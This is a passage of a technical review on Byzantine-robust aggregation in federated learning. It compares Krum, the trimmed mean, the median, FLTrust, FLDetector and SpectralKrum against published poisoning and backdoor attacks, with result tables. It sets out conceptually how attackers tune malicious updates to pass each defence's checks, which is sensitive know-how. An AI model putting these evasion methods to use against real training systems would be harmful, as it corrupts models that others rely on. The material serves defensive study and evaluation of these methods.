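Attacking the trimmed mean or the median requires no search. For each parameter, the attackers send values beyond the most extreme honest value in the harmful direction, which Fang and colleagues showed is the best attack for this objective. If the attackers can't see the honest values, they send values three to four standard deviations from the mean of their own clients' values.

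### Error rates with 20 attackers among 100 clients

Fang and colleagues gave the server the true number of attackers. Each honest client took one gradient step per round on a batch of 32 examples, or 64 for Fashion-MNIST. The data were not i.i.d. For the digits, the clients were split into ten groups, and half the images of each digit went to that digit's own group. The table gives the final model's test error rate with no attack, with an attacker who has partial knowledge, and with one who has full knowledge.

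| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.14 / 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.29 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.11 / 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.06 / 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.28 / 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 0.16 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.21 / 0.29 |
| Colorectal tissue images, neural network | 0.29 / 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.57 / 0.63 |
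| Breast cancer records, neural network | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.18 |

For the MNIST network under Krum, random updates and label flipping both gave an error of 0.10, slightly below the 0.11 without an attack. Krum would have looked safe in a test with only those two attacks. The computed attack raised the error to 0.77, and hiding the honest updates from the attackers lowered it only to 0.75. On Fashion-MNIST, the computed attack left Krum's model no better than random guessing among ten classes.

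Label flipping did raise Krum's error on some data, from 0.29 to 0.43 on the tissue images and from 0.03 to 0.14 on the breast cancer records. Fang and colleagues also tried a stronger form of data poisoning on a smaller MNIST task, where they took ten days to compute 240 poisoned training examples. These raised Krum's error from 0.23 to at most 0.25, while the attack on the updates raised it to 0.89.

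Krum did worst on every dataset except the breast cancer records. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because Krum uses a single client's update, while the other two rules combine values from many clients. Even without an attack, the MNIST network had an error of 0.11 under Krum, compared with 0.04 under plain averaging.

The training error kept falling until convergence during the attack, so an operator would have seen no sudden rise to prompt them to go back to an earlier model. Even when the server kept the model with the lowest test error from the whole run, Krum's error on MNIST was still 0.70.

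#### The bound and the accuracy

Fang and colleagues argue that these results are compatible with the proven error rates, because the rates leave out constants. For MNIST, with 600 images per client, the rate for the trimmed mean gives about 0.004 without attackers and 0.012 with 20. A constant of 100 would turn 0.012 into 1.2 without changing the rate. The rate also describes error in the parameters, which doesn't translate directly into a share of misclassified images. The theory best covers models like logistic regression, and for logistic regression on MNIST the attack raised the trimmed mean's classification error from 0.12 to 0.52.

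The argument is right about what an order-of-magnitude bound can guarantee. But the experiments don't meet the bounds' assumptions, so they don't measure how loose the bounds are. The clients' data differed by design, and with batches of 32, Krum's noise condition would have held only if the noise of a single example were less than about 16% of the gradient's length. The results do show that the guarantees don't carry over to an ordinary training set-up, which operators need to know.

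Differences between the clients' data probably don't explain Krum's failure. As Fang and colleagues made the data less alike, the attacks on the trimmed mean and the median became steadily more harmful, while the damage to Krum varied without a clear trend.

#### Guessing the wrong rule

An operator could keep the aggregation rule secret. Fang and colleagues tested how much this would help against attackers with partial knowledge, using logistic regression on MNIST.

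| Attack designed for | Error under Krum | Error under trimmed mean | Error under median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The attack designed for the trimmed mean did not affect Krum because its updates lie too far from the honest ones. An update 3.5 standard deviations out in every parameter has a squared distance of about 13dσ² from each honest update, compared with 2dσ² between honest updates. Its Krum score is about five times that of an honest client. The attack designed for Krum stays close enough to pass under any of the three rules, but it does less harm when the server combines many clients' values.

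Keeping the aggregation rule secret gives little protection if attackers can guess that it is related to Krum. The attack designed for Krum also raised Bulyan's error from 0.14 to 0.38 with 20 attackers among 100 clients, a number within the limit that Bulyan's theory allows. Bulyan's second step removes values that stand out in a single parameter, but this attack spreads its shift evenly across parameters. When Fang and colleagues rejected updates that raised the loss on a validation set, Krum's error was still 0.58.

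### A finer search and attacks that need no rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced the coarse search with a finer one and let the direction of the attack vary. All attackers send the same update, the honest average plus γ·p, where p is a fixed direction. They tried three directions: the negative of the average scaled to length 1, the negative of its signs, and the negative standard deviation of each parameter. The attackers start with a large γ and lower it until the rule accepts the update, then raise and lower it in ever smaller steps to approach the largest value that passes. In the idealised example, this would find a shift of nearly 1.28σ per parameter, where halving stopped at 0.66σ.

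The attackers' goal depends on the rule. Against Krum, they try to get the server to select the malicious update. Against the median and the trimmed mean, they maximise the distance between the output and the honest average. Against m-Krum, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call Multi-Krum, they look for the largest γ at which all f malicious updates are selected. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, m-Krum can select at most 27 updates. If all 10 malicious updates are selected, they make up at least 37% of the average, compared with 20% if the server had averaged all 50 updates.

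An attack's effect depends heavily on the direction of the malicious update. Against Krum on MNIST, reversing the signs lowered accuracy by 24.1 points, while reversing the average raised it by 4.7. Attackers can find a damaging direction by simulating training on their own data. When 20 malicious clients simulated a small federation of 20 honest clients and 4 attackers, the direction that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most in the real training.

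#### Min-max and min-sum

Two further attacks don't require knowledge of the rule. They assume only that a robust rule will tolerate an update that lies among the honest ones, and they choose the largest γ that satisfies a condition on distances:

- Min-max: the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- Min-sum: the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates is no larger than the largest such sum for an honest update.

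The min-sum condition allows the malicious update to lie as far from the honest average as the furthest honest update does, because a sum of squared distances to a fixed set of points depends only on the distance from their average. If honest noise is independent across the d parameters, with standard deviation σ in each, both conditions allow a shift of about √d·σ. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, Krum would accept up to 1.27 times that. Real updates are less regular, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that min-max usually allows a larger shift than min-sum, sometimes large enough for Krum to reject the update.

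The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the data were i.i.d. and 20% of clients were malicious and saw all honest updates. The Purchase dataset consists of shopping records in 100 classes.

| Data and rule | Accuracy, no attack | Fang and colleagues | Rule-specific | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 43.6 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
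| CIFAR10, trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR10, median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 40.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| MNIST, Krum | 88.6% | 20.5 | 33.9 | 12.4 | 0.1 | 28.5 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 96.2% | 1.8 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| MNIST, median | 93.2% | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Purchase, Krum | 62.1% | 6.0 | 61.3 | −15.8 | 60.6 | 59.1 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 92.0% | 1.8 | 23.4 | 2.3 | 16.9 | 5.4 |
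| Purchase, median | 87.4% | 0.2 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 11.6 | 11.3 |

The rule-specific attack reduced models trained with Krum to random guessing on CIFAR10 and Purchase when attackers controlled 5% of clients, even if they saw none of the honest updates. Attackers using min-sum, who neither saw those updates nor knew the rule, needed 10% of clients to do the same on Purchase.

The *A Little Is Enough* attack raised Krum's accuracy on the Purchase dataset by almost 16 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to a regularising effect of the attack's small shifts. A likely mechanism is that the attackers send an update very close to the honest average, which has far less noise than any single client's update. When Krum selects it, the server gets most of the benefit of averaging, which Krum otherwise gives up.

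The comparison with Fang and colleagues' attack may be a little unfair. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe that attack as starting from the honest average, but the published version starts from zero, meaning no change to the model. Fang and colleagues had also tried starting from the honest update that Krum would have selected, and found it less effective. If Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments follow their description, they tested a weaker version of the attack. The gap between it and the rule-specific attack is probably too wide for the starting point to explain fully, especially on Purchase.

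Small differences in the table also mean little, since each figure is an average of only three runs. Against m-Krum on CIFAR10, for instance, the min-max attack did 3.9 points more damage when the attackers knew less, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to chance.

Attacks did less harm when the server sampled 10 of the 50 CIFAR10 clients in each round. The rule-specific attack then lowered Krum's accuracy by 34.0 points instead of 43.6, and the trimmed mean's by 14.0 instead of 45.8. Some rounds include few or no attackers, and honest clients can repair the model in those rounds. A federation of 50 clients is still far smaller than a population of phones, and Shejwalkar and colleagues later wrote that the real effect of poisoning on production systems is not fully understood.

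### Looking for the direction that attackers share

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr drew a lesson for defenders from these results. The attacked models did converge, only to poor ones, so a proof of convergence is not enough, and a rule should aim to remove malicious updates. Their own rule, divide-and-conquer (DnC), relies on the fact that attackers who all send the same shift stretch the set of updates along one direction:

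1. The server picks a random sample of parameters, 10,000 in the experiments, and ignores the rest for now.
2. It subtracts the average update and finds the direction along which the updates vary most.
3. It scores each update by its squared distance from the average along that direction and discards the highest-scoring ones. With i.i.d. data it discards f.
4. It can repeat this with fresh samples. It then averages, over all parameters, the updates that survived every time.

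Sampling keeps the computation affordable, since finding that direction for a full update with millions of parameters would take too much time and memory.

The supporting theorem concerns two groups of updates whose variance in any direction is at most σ². If a share ε of all updates is malicious, the method separates the groups when the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. For 20% attackers, the averages must be about 5.5σ apart. This distance doesn't depend on the number of parameters, whereas Krum accepts a total shift of about 1,280σ in a model with a million parameters. However, up to a share ε of each group can still fall on the wrong side. The theorem also applies to whole distributions, while the server has to estimate the direction from perhaps 100 updates with 10,000 parameters each.

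In the tests with i.i.d. data, attackers had full knowledge, and one adaptive attack searched for the largest γ at which DnC kept all the malicious updates. This attack caused DnC's worst losses. They were 6.1 points on CIFAR10 and 1.9 on MNIST, compared with 36.8 and 4.4 for the best earlier rule. The attack got past the filter only with shifts too small to do much damage.

The adaptive attack used the same three directions as before, all of which spread the shift over many parameters. Random sampling seems to leave the server more vulnerable to an attack that concentrates the shift in a few parameters. In these experiments the server drew one sample per round. If a model has a million parameters and an attacker changes only one, there is a 99% chance that the sample misses it. The rest of the update can look average, so the server keeps the update and averages in the altered parameter,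 however large the change. Bulyan would catch this easily. Drawing more samples per round would reduce the risk but require more computation.

DnC also depends on the malicious updates pointing in a similar direction, as they do when every attacker sends the same one. *XFED* (2026), however, proposes an attack on Byzantine-robust rules in which the malicious clients do not collude.

On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, DnC failed when attackers could see the honest updates, with the min-sum attack cutting accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. Honest updates on this dataset already point in many directions, so the attackers' shared direction doesn't stand out. When attackers couldn't see the honest updates, accuracy under DnC stayed at or above 73.9%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give 66.4% for Krum, the best earlier rule, in that case, but their own results show Krum falling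 to 61.3% under min-sum, so DnC's advantage is larger than they state.

### Backdoors built to be selected

To plant a backdoor under Krum, an attacker has to get its update selected without ruining the model. Krum makes backdoors easier to plant in one respect, because the selected update takes effect undiluted. With averaging, an attacker among ten clients must enlarge its update about tenfold to offset the dilution, which makes the update conspicuous.

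Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested Krum with a single attacker among ten clients with i.i.d. data. The attacker wanted the model to classify one Fashion-MNIST image of a sandal as a sneaker. In the simpler of their two attacks, the attacker trains only on that image with the wrong label and doubles the resulting update. Krum selected this update in 34 of 40 rounds, whereas random selection would have picked it in about four. The attack failed as a backdoor because it ruined the model's overall accuracy.

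A single attacker has no copies of its update nearby, so that update must be closer to the honest ones than they are to each other. The attack probably achieved this by sending an update close to zero. Once the model confidently gives the wrong label, training on that one picture changes almost nothing, and Bhagoji and colleagues observed that under averaging the malicious updates were sparse and moved closer to the honest ones over time. An update near zero has a squared distance of about ‖g‖² + dσ² from each honest update. This is less than the 2dσ² between honest clients whenever the gradient g is shorter than the typical honest error. Krum then selects the near-zero update, and the model stops learning.

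The second attack teaches the model the wrong label but keeps it accurate on other pictures. The attacker repeatedly takes a step towards the wrong label, enlarges it, and then takes ten steps that lower the loss on its ordinary training data and keep the update close to the previous round's honest average. Krum selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

The simpler attack's success does not contradict Krum's proposition on Byzantine resilience, although Bhagoji and colleagues present it that way. The proposition assumes unbiased gradients with little noise, whereas these clients trained for five passes over their data before sending an update. The alternating attack is outside the proposition's scope, because the proposition concerns convergence and the model did converge. That attack did better than the simpler one against Krum but failed against the coordinate-wise median, where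 the simpler one planted the wrong label and left the model accurate.

#### Krum-Proxy

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, built a backdoor attack around Krum's score itself. Their attackers know that the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum but don't see honest updates. In each round they proceed as follows:

1. They train six clean models on separate parts of their own data, varying the learning rate and the number of passes. The six resulting updates serve as a stand-in for the honest clients.
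2. They train the backdoor on a mixture of clean and triggered images, with no concern for stealth.
3. They continue at half the learning rate and add penalties for an unusual length, for distance from the two best-scoring clean updates, and for a smooth approximation of the Krum score, computed from the nearest clean updates.
4. If the result is still too far from the best-scoring clean update, they pull it up to three quarters of the way back. They then rescale it to a typical length.

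The separate backdoor stage matters because the penalties would otherwise interfere with learning the trigger. When Subramanian and colleagues merged the two stages, accuracy on clean images fell below 75% in 22 of the rounds after the backdoor had taken hold, compared with 3 rounds for the full attack.

The main test used CIFAR-10, 100 clients and a small network of about 270,000 parameters. In each of 100 rounds, the server sampled ten clients, three of them malicious, which is the most that Krum allows. The comparison attacks were a backdoor attack in which the attacker simply enlarges the malicious update, and constrain-and-scale, an older method that limits the update's length and direction.

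| Rule | Attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Enlarged backdoor | 7.9% | 84.0% |
| Krum | Constrain-and-scale | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| Krum | Krum-Proxy | 100% | 91.8% |
| Multi-Krum | Enlarged backdoor | 5.4% | 94.4% |
| Multi-Krum | Constrain-and-scale | 99.5% | 93.0% |
| Multi-Krum | Krum-Proxy | 99.7% | 93.1% |

Under Krum-Proxy, Krum selected a malicious update in 29 rounds, up from 9 in the comparison run. Three of the ten clients were malicious, so random selection would have picked one in about 30 rounds. Krum-Proxy therefore made malicious updates about as likely to be selected as honest ones. The backdoor persisted between these selections, and its success rate stayed above 90% in 63 rounds, compared with 24 for constrain-and-scale. Multi-Krum included 58.3% of the malicious updates, up from 20.7%, but this made almost no difference to the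 final result because constrain-and-scale already succeeded 99.5% of the time.

The attack's success seems to depend more on imitating honest variation well than on the details of the rule. Removing the approximate Krum score lowered average backdoor success over the whole run only from 88.1% to 86.2%, although average accuracy on clean images fell by five points. Replacing the six varied clean updates with a single one had a larger effect on backdoor success, lowering the average to 76.1%. The attack also reached 97.7% success against the trimmed mean, for which Subramanian and colleagues had not designed it.

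The attack's main acknowledged limitation is that it depends on this imitation. The attackers need data similar to everyone else's, and if honest updates cluster very tightly, even a small deviation can keep Krum from selecting a malicious update. In tests where clients' data differed strongly, the attack still reached 98.2% success. The attack takes about 1.3 times as long to run as constrain-and-scale.

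The experiments don't establish that Krum-Proxy is stronger than earlier attacks designed to evade robust rules, because they include none of those from 2019 to 2021. Only the full-knowledge version of Fang and colleagues' attack needs to observe other clients' updates, though Subramanian and colleagues cite this requirement as a difference between that attack and their own. The partial-knowledge version raised Krum's error on MNIST from 0.11 to 0.75, but it aimed to make the model inaccurate, not to plant a backdoor. The backdoor attack of Baruch and colleagues would be a closer comparison, because it also uses the attackers' own clients to estimate how much honest updates vary, and it had already worked against Krum in 2019.

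## Defences that give the server more information

Krum scores an update only by its distance from the others in the same round. Attackers can calculate these distances, and they submit some of the neighbouring updates. Several later defences therefore use evidence that is harder for attackers to control, such as labelled examples held by the server or records of earlier rounds. Each of these defences relies on a new assumption about the evidence it uses.

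### Testing updates on validation data

Fang and colleagues tried a defence of this kind against their own attack. The server holds a small validation set, in their tests 100 labelled images, and checks each client in turn:

1. It runs its aggregation rule on all the updates to get model A, and on all except client i's to get model B.
2. It subtracts B's error rate on the validation set from A's. The difference measures the harm client i does.
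3. It discards the f updates with the largest differences and aggregates the rest.

Error-rate-based rejection tests each client's update by aggregating a global model with it and another without it, then comparing the two models' error rates on validation images. Loss-based rejection compares their losses instead. Both methods assume that the validation images are clean and resemble the clients' data, and the server still has to know f, the number of malicious clients.

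The tests used logistic regression on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them attackers who had no access to the honest updates. Without an attack, the error was between 0.12 and 0.14 under all three rules.

| Rule | Attack designed for | No rejection | Error-based | Loss-based | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
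| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Loss-based rejection completely eliminated the effect of the attack designed for the trimmed mean. Error-based rejection did much worse, probably because the error rate on 100 images changes only in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one client in 100 rarely changes it by that much. In several cases rejection raised the error, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the server discarding honest updates.

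Krum's error stayed high under every version of the defence, probably because the attackers send near-copies of one update. If the server leaves out one copy, Krum selects another, so models A and B are almost the same and no single attacker appears harmful. The defence may have helped a little in rounds where Krum had only narrowly selected an attacker's update, because removing one copy would then make it select an honest one.

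A server can avoid this problem by scoring each update separately. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), the server ranks updates by a proxy for the true loss and uses only the best ones. This requires only one honest client per round, but the proxy has to rank updates correctly. An update with low loss on clean examples can also still contain a backdoor.

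### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, used trusted data to give the server an update of its own. The server collects about 100 clean examples, called the root dataset, and trains on them each round just as a client would. It then compares every client's update gᵢ with its own update g₀:

1. The client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
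2. The server rescales gᵢ to the length of g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). An honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and a trust score of 0.8. An attacker sends (−6, −8). Its cosine is −0.6, so its score is zero and the output is the honest update. If the attacker sends (6, −8) instead, its score is 0.6 and the server shortens its update to (0.6, −0.8). The output is then

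(0.8·(0.8, 0.6) + 0.6·(0.6, −0.8)) / 1.4 ≈ (0.71, 0)

The attacker cancelled the honest client's second parameter but could not reverse the first. In general, every update with a positive score points at least partly along the server's update, so the output does too. If the server's update is accurate, this stops the reversed updates that Krum accepts when they are short enough.

FLTrust needs clean, trusted data that resemble the clients' data, but it doesn't need an honest majority or a known f. Cao and colleagues suggest that a provider could get these data by paying people to label examples, or by asking its employees to type, as Google did for Gboard.

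#### Results with representative data

In the main tests, 20% of clients were attackers, and the root dataset had 100 examples drawn from the same distribution as the clients' pooled data. The attacks included label flipping, the attacks designed for Krum and for the trimmed mean, and an adaptive attack on FLTrust. The last column gives each rule's highest error under any of these attacks.

| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Krum, no attack | Krum, worst attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack |
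|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, uneven | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST, uneven | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phone sensor records | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Tissue images, uneven | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The clients still contributed most of what the model learned. On uneven MNIST, a server that trained only on its own 100 examples had an error of 0.21. The rule also needed both its cut-off at zero and its rescaling. Without the cut-off, the error was 0.28 with no attack and at least 0.90 under every attack. Without rescaling, an enlarged backdoor update raised the error to 0.94.

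FLTrust also withstood the adaptive attack when 40% to 60% of clients were attackers, depending on the dataset. The attackers were assumed to know the server's own update, which is a strong assumption, but their search was limited. Each attacker started from the attack on the trimmed mean and tried only 100 random directions per round, in an MNIST model with well over 100,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

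One possible weakness is that noise lowers honest clients' trust scores. If an honest update and the server's update each contain noise three times as long as the true gradient, the cosine between them is about 0.1. An attacker who knew the server's update could send one at 45 degrees to it and score 0.71, which would give the attacker about seven times the weight of an honest client.

The theory doesn't settle how much damage this could do. Cao and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded for any number of attackers when the loss is strongly convex and all the data come from one distribution. But a central step in the proof limits the output's distance from the true gradient only to three times the error in the server's update plus twice the gradient's length. Even with a perfect server update, this would allow an output exactly opposite to the gradient, so the bound alone doesn't show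 that training makes progress.

#### When the trusted data are unrepresentative

Cao and colleagues then drew a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. Each cell gives the error without an attack and under the adaptive attack. A share of 10% matches the overall data.

| Share from one class | MNIST, uneven | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.20 |
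| 40% | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

A moderate imbalance did little harm, but a larger one can remove the protection while the model remains fairly accurate when no one attacks it. When 80% of the trusted Fashion-MNIST images came from one class, the model's error was 0.16 without an attack, so an operator would have little reason to suspect that an attacker could raise it to 0.90. The tests varied only the balance of classes, but employees' typing could also differ from the public's in ways that are harder to measure.

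Some recent proposals try to reduce the need for trusted data. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the server's small clean dataset with synthetic examples, so it depends on those examples being realistic. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces trusted data with at least two clients known to be honest. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, groups nearby points, and uses the known clients to identify the honest group. A consortium of banks might have such clients, but a break-in at one of them would corrupt the reference used to identify that group. Zhang and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know the aggregation rule, so their threat model excludes attacks designed to defeat the grouping step.

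### Predicting each client's next update

FLDetector uses past rounds instead of trusted data. When the model's parameters move a little, an honest client's gradient should change by a predictable amount. According to Khan and colleagues, the server predicts each client's update as

predicted update = client's previous update + H·(w_now − w_before)

Here w is the parameter vector and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The full Hessian has d² entries, so the server uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the product H·(w_now − w_before) from recent changes in the model and the updates.

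Suppose the model has one parameter, a client's previous gradient was 1.2, the Hessian is 2 and the parameter has moved by −0.1. The predicted gradient is 1.2 + 2 × (−0.1) = 1.0. If the client sends 1.1, its distance from the prediction is 0.1, and if it sends −1.0, the distance is 2.0. The server combines each client's distances over several rounds into a suspicion score, then uses a clustering algorithm to check whether the clients fall into distinct groups. If they do, the server removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

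FLDetector assumes that the same clients return round after round, and that honest updates are easier to predict than malicious ones. Khan and colleagues point out that the first assumption rules out most phone systems. *FedRecover* (2022) notes that the method also uses one approximate Hessian for all clients, so it works best when their data are similar. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to detect attackers accurately when clients' data differed. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) says that existing detection methods often misclassify honest clients as malicious, especially when backdoor and untargeted attacks occur together.

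#### An attack that stays predictable

Khan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that makes each malicious update as predictable as the average honest one. Each attacker calculates the server's prediction for its own next update and adds a perturbation to it. The perturbation's length is the average distance between honest clients' actual and predicted updates, and its direction is one of those that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used.

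The prediction starts from the attacker's own previous update, so the perturbations can accumulate. If the perturbation P keeps the same direction and length for ten rounds, and the Hessian term changes little, the attacker's update ends up about 10P from where it started without ever being unusually hard to predict.

With 20% attackers, FLDetector made the following errors:

| Dataset | FedSGD: attackers missed | FedSGD: honest clients accused | FedAvg: attackers missed | FedAvg: honest clients accused |
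|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

FLDetector missed every attacker in 20 of the 32 settings tested, where between 5% and 20% of clients were attackers. Khan and colleagues write that it caught all of them in one setting, but their results show two, both on CIFAR-10 under FedSGD. In those two settings, it also wrongly flagged 21% and 37% of honest clients.

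The FEMNIST results are weak evidence about the adaptive attack, because FLDetector also missed every malicious client there when Khan and colleagues only added small amounts of noise to features or labels. But it detected those simpler disturbances perfectly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the attack's design clearly mattered there. These figures measure only detection, and an attacker that escapes detection doesn't necessarily do much damage.

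*SecureAFL* (2026) uses similar predictions to relax another of Krum's assumptions, that all clients send their updates in the same round. When one update arrives, the server estimates what the other clients would have sent and, if the new update looks reliable, aggregates it with those estimates. But estimates based on a malicious client's past updates are malicious too, so the server still needs a robust aggregation rule.

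### SpectralKrum

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, keep Krum but let past rounds determine which distances it uses. They argue that honest training mostly moves the model along a small number of directions, even when clients' data differ. The server therefore works as follows:

1. It stores its last 50 aggregated updates and drops the longest and shortest 10% of them.
2. It finds the main directions in which the rest vary, and projects each client's new update onto these directions.
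3. It scores the projected updates with Krum and keeps the n − f − 2 best.
4. Of these, it discards any whose remainder, the part outside the main directions, is unusually long compared with the stored updates. It averages the survivors, or uses the update with the smallest remainder if none survive.

The new assumption is that earlier outputs were mostly clean and that honest updates will keep following similar directions. Attackers could exploit this by gradually shifting the stored history towards a direction they choose. Tripathi and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, called buffer-drift, and another called adaptive-steer, which keeps malicious updates close to the main directions.

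The server sampled 10 of 100 clients in each round, and the clients held very uneven shares of CIFAR-10. The table below gives accuracy with two attackers, averaged over all training rounds, so final accuracy may be higher.

| Attack | Krum | Multi-Krum | SpectralKrum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 51.7% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
| Reversed updates | 26.4% | 50.9% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
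| Adaptive-steer | 26.4% | 51.0% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Buffer-drift | 27.4% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 54.7% |
| Label flipping | 27.3% | 50.4% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Min-max | 26.4% | 50.8% | 48.7% | 56.4% |

Tripathi and colleagues report that SpectralKrum has little advantage against label flipping and min-max, because those updates stay within the directions of honest training. Their min-max subtracts a fixed multiple of the honest standard deviation, so it is closer to the attack in *A Little Is Enough*. They describe SpectralKrum as matching or exceeding Multi-Krum against the two attacks aimed at its history, but it was about one point behind on adaptive-steer and level on buffer-drift. Both methods beat ordinary Krum by a wide margin. SpectralKrum took 1,312 milliseconds per round, compared with 8 for Multi-Krum.

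So averaging several updates may explain most of the gain over Krum. The filter in step 4 may even reduce accuracy by rejecting many honest updates, because its threshold comes from averaged updates, which are less noisy than any one client's. The published settings also conflict with the description of the method. Dropping the longest and shortest stored updates leaves 40, which span at most 40 directions, but the default setting is 50 directions. In that case the server is supposed to fall back on the coordinate-wise median, so the experiments presumably used fewer directions.

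### When the server cannot see individual updates

These defences all require the server to inspect each client's update. An update can reveal something about the client's data, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the sum.

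Suppose honest clients A and B want to send 1.0 and 1.2, and malicious client C wants to send −8. After adding and subtracting their random numbers, they might send 2.0, −11.8 and 4.0. The sum is still −5.8 because the random numbers cancel, but B now looks like the outlier and C looks harmless. Real protocols draw the random numbers so that a masked update carries no information about the original.

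Hiding individual updates from the server strengthens privacy but weakens protection against malicious clients. Krum assumes that the server sees each update separately. Without that access, the server also can't leave out one client at a time, compare an update's direction with a trusted one, or keep a history for each client. It can only average the updates, and a single attacker can control the average.

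#### Robust rules under encryption

One response is to use cryptography to run the robust rule without revealing the updates. Krum suits this fairly well because it needs only the distances between updates. Clients can split their updates into random-looking shares and divide the shares among several parties, which jointly compute the distances without seeing any update. This assumes that the parties do not pool their shares, and it adds computation and communication for every pair of clients.

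Plain Krum has a further problem because it outputs one client's entire update. Even if the selection is perfectly private, this output reveals to the server what secure aggregation was meant to hide. Multi-Krum avoids this by returning an average.

A compromise with less overhead is to sum updates securely within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. The groups have to be small because one attacker can corrupt a group's average. If 20% of clients are attackers and the server forms groups at random, about 51% of groups of three contain no attacker, but only 33% of groups of five. Krum needs most groups to be free of attackers, so groups of five would be too large. But an average over three clients hides each client's update only slightly.

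#### Norm bounding

The other response is to limit what any client can contribute, without judging whether the client is honest. Norm bounding shortens every update longer than a threshold G to length G. A server that sees the updates can do this itself, as *SecureAFL* does in its first round. Under secure aggregation, each client has to shorten its own update and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the hidden update is short enough without revealing it. The server can then average as usual.

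Norm bounding limits each update's length, whereas centered clipping limits its distance from the previous output. With f attackers among n clients and a length limit of G, the malicious part of the average is at most f·G/n long. Suppose G equals the typical length of an honest update and 20% of clients are attackers. If the attackers all send updates of length G directly against the true gradient, they reverse the average only when the gradient is shorter than G/4, or about 0.26 times the typical honest error. Plain averaging with a length limit is therefore safer than Krum against this attack, because in the same idealised setting Krum can select a reversed update once the gradient is shorter than about 1.28 times that error.

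With 0.1% attackers, the gradient would have to be shorter than about a thousandth of G, so norm bounding suits large phone populations much better than a consortium of ten banks. It assumes that attackers are few and that the server can choose a sensible G, but secure aggregation also hides the lengths of honest updates, which the server would need to choose G. Norm bounding also doesn't stop a backdoor that fits within the limit.

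## Clients whose data differ

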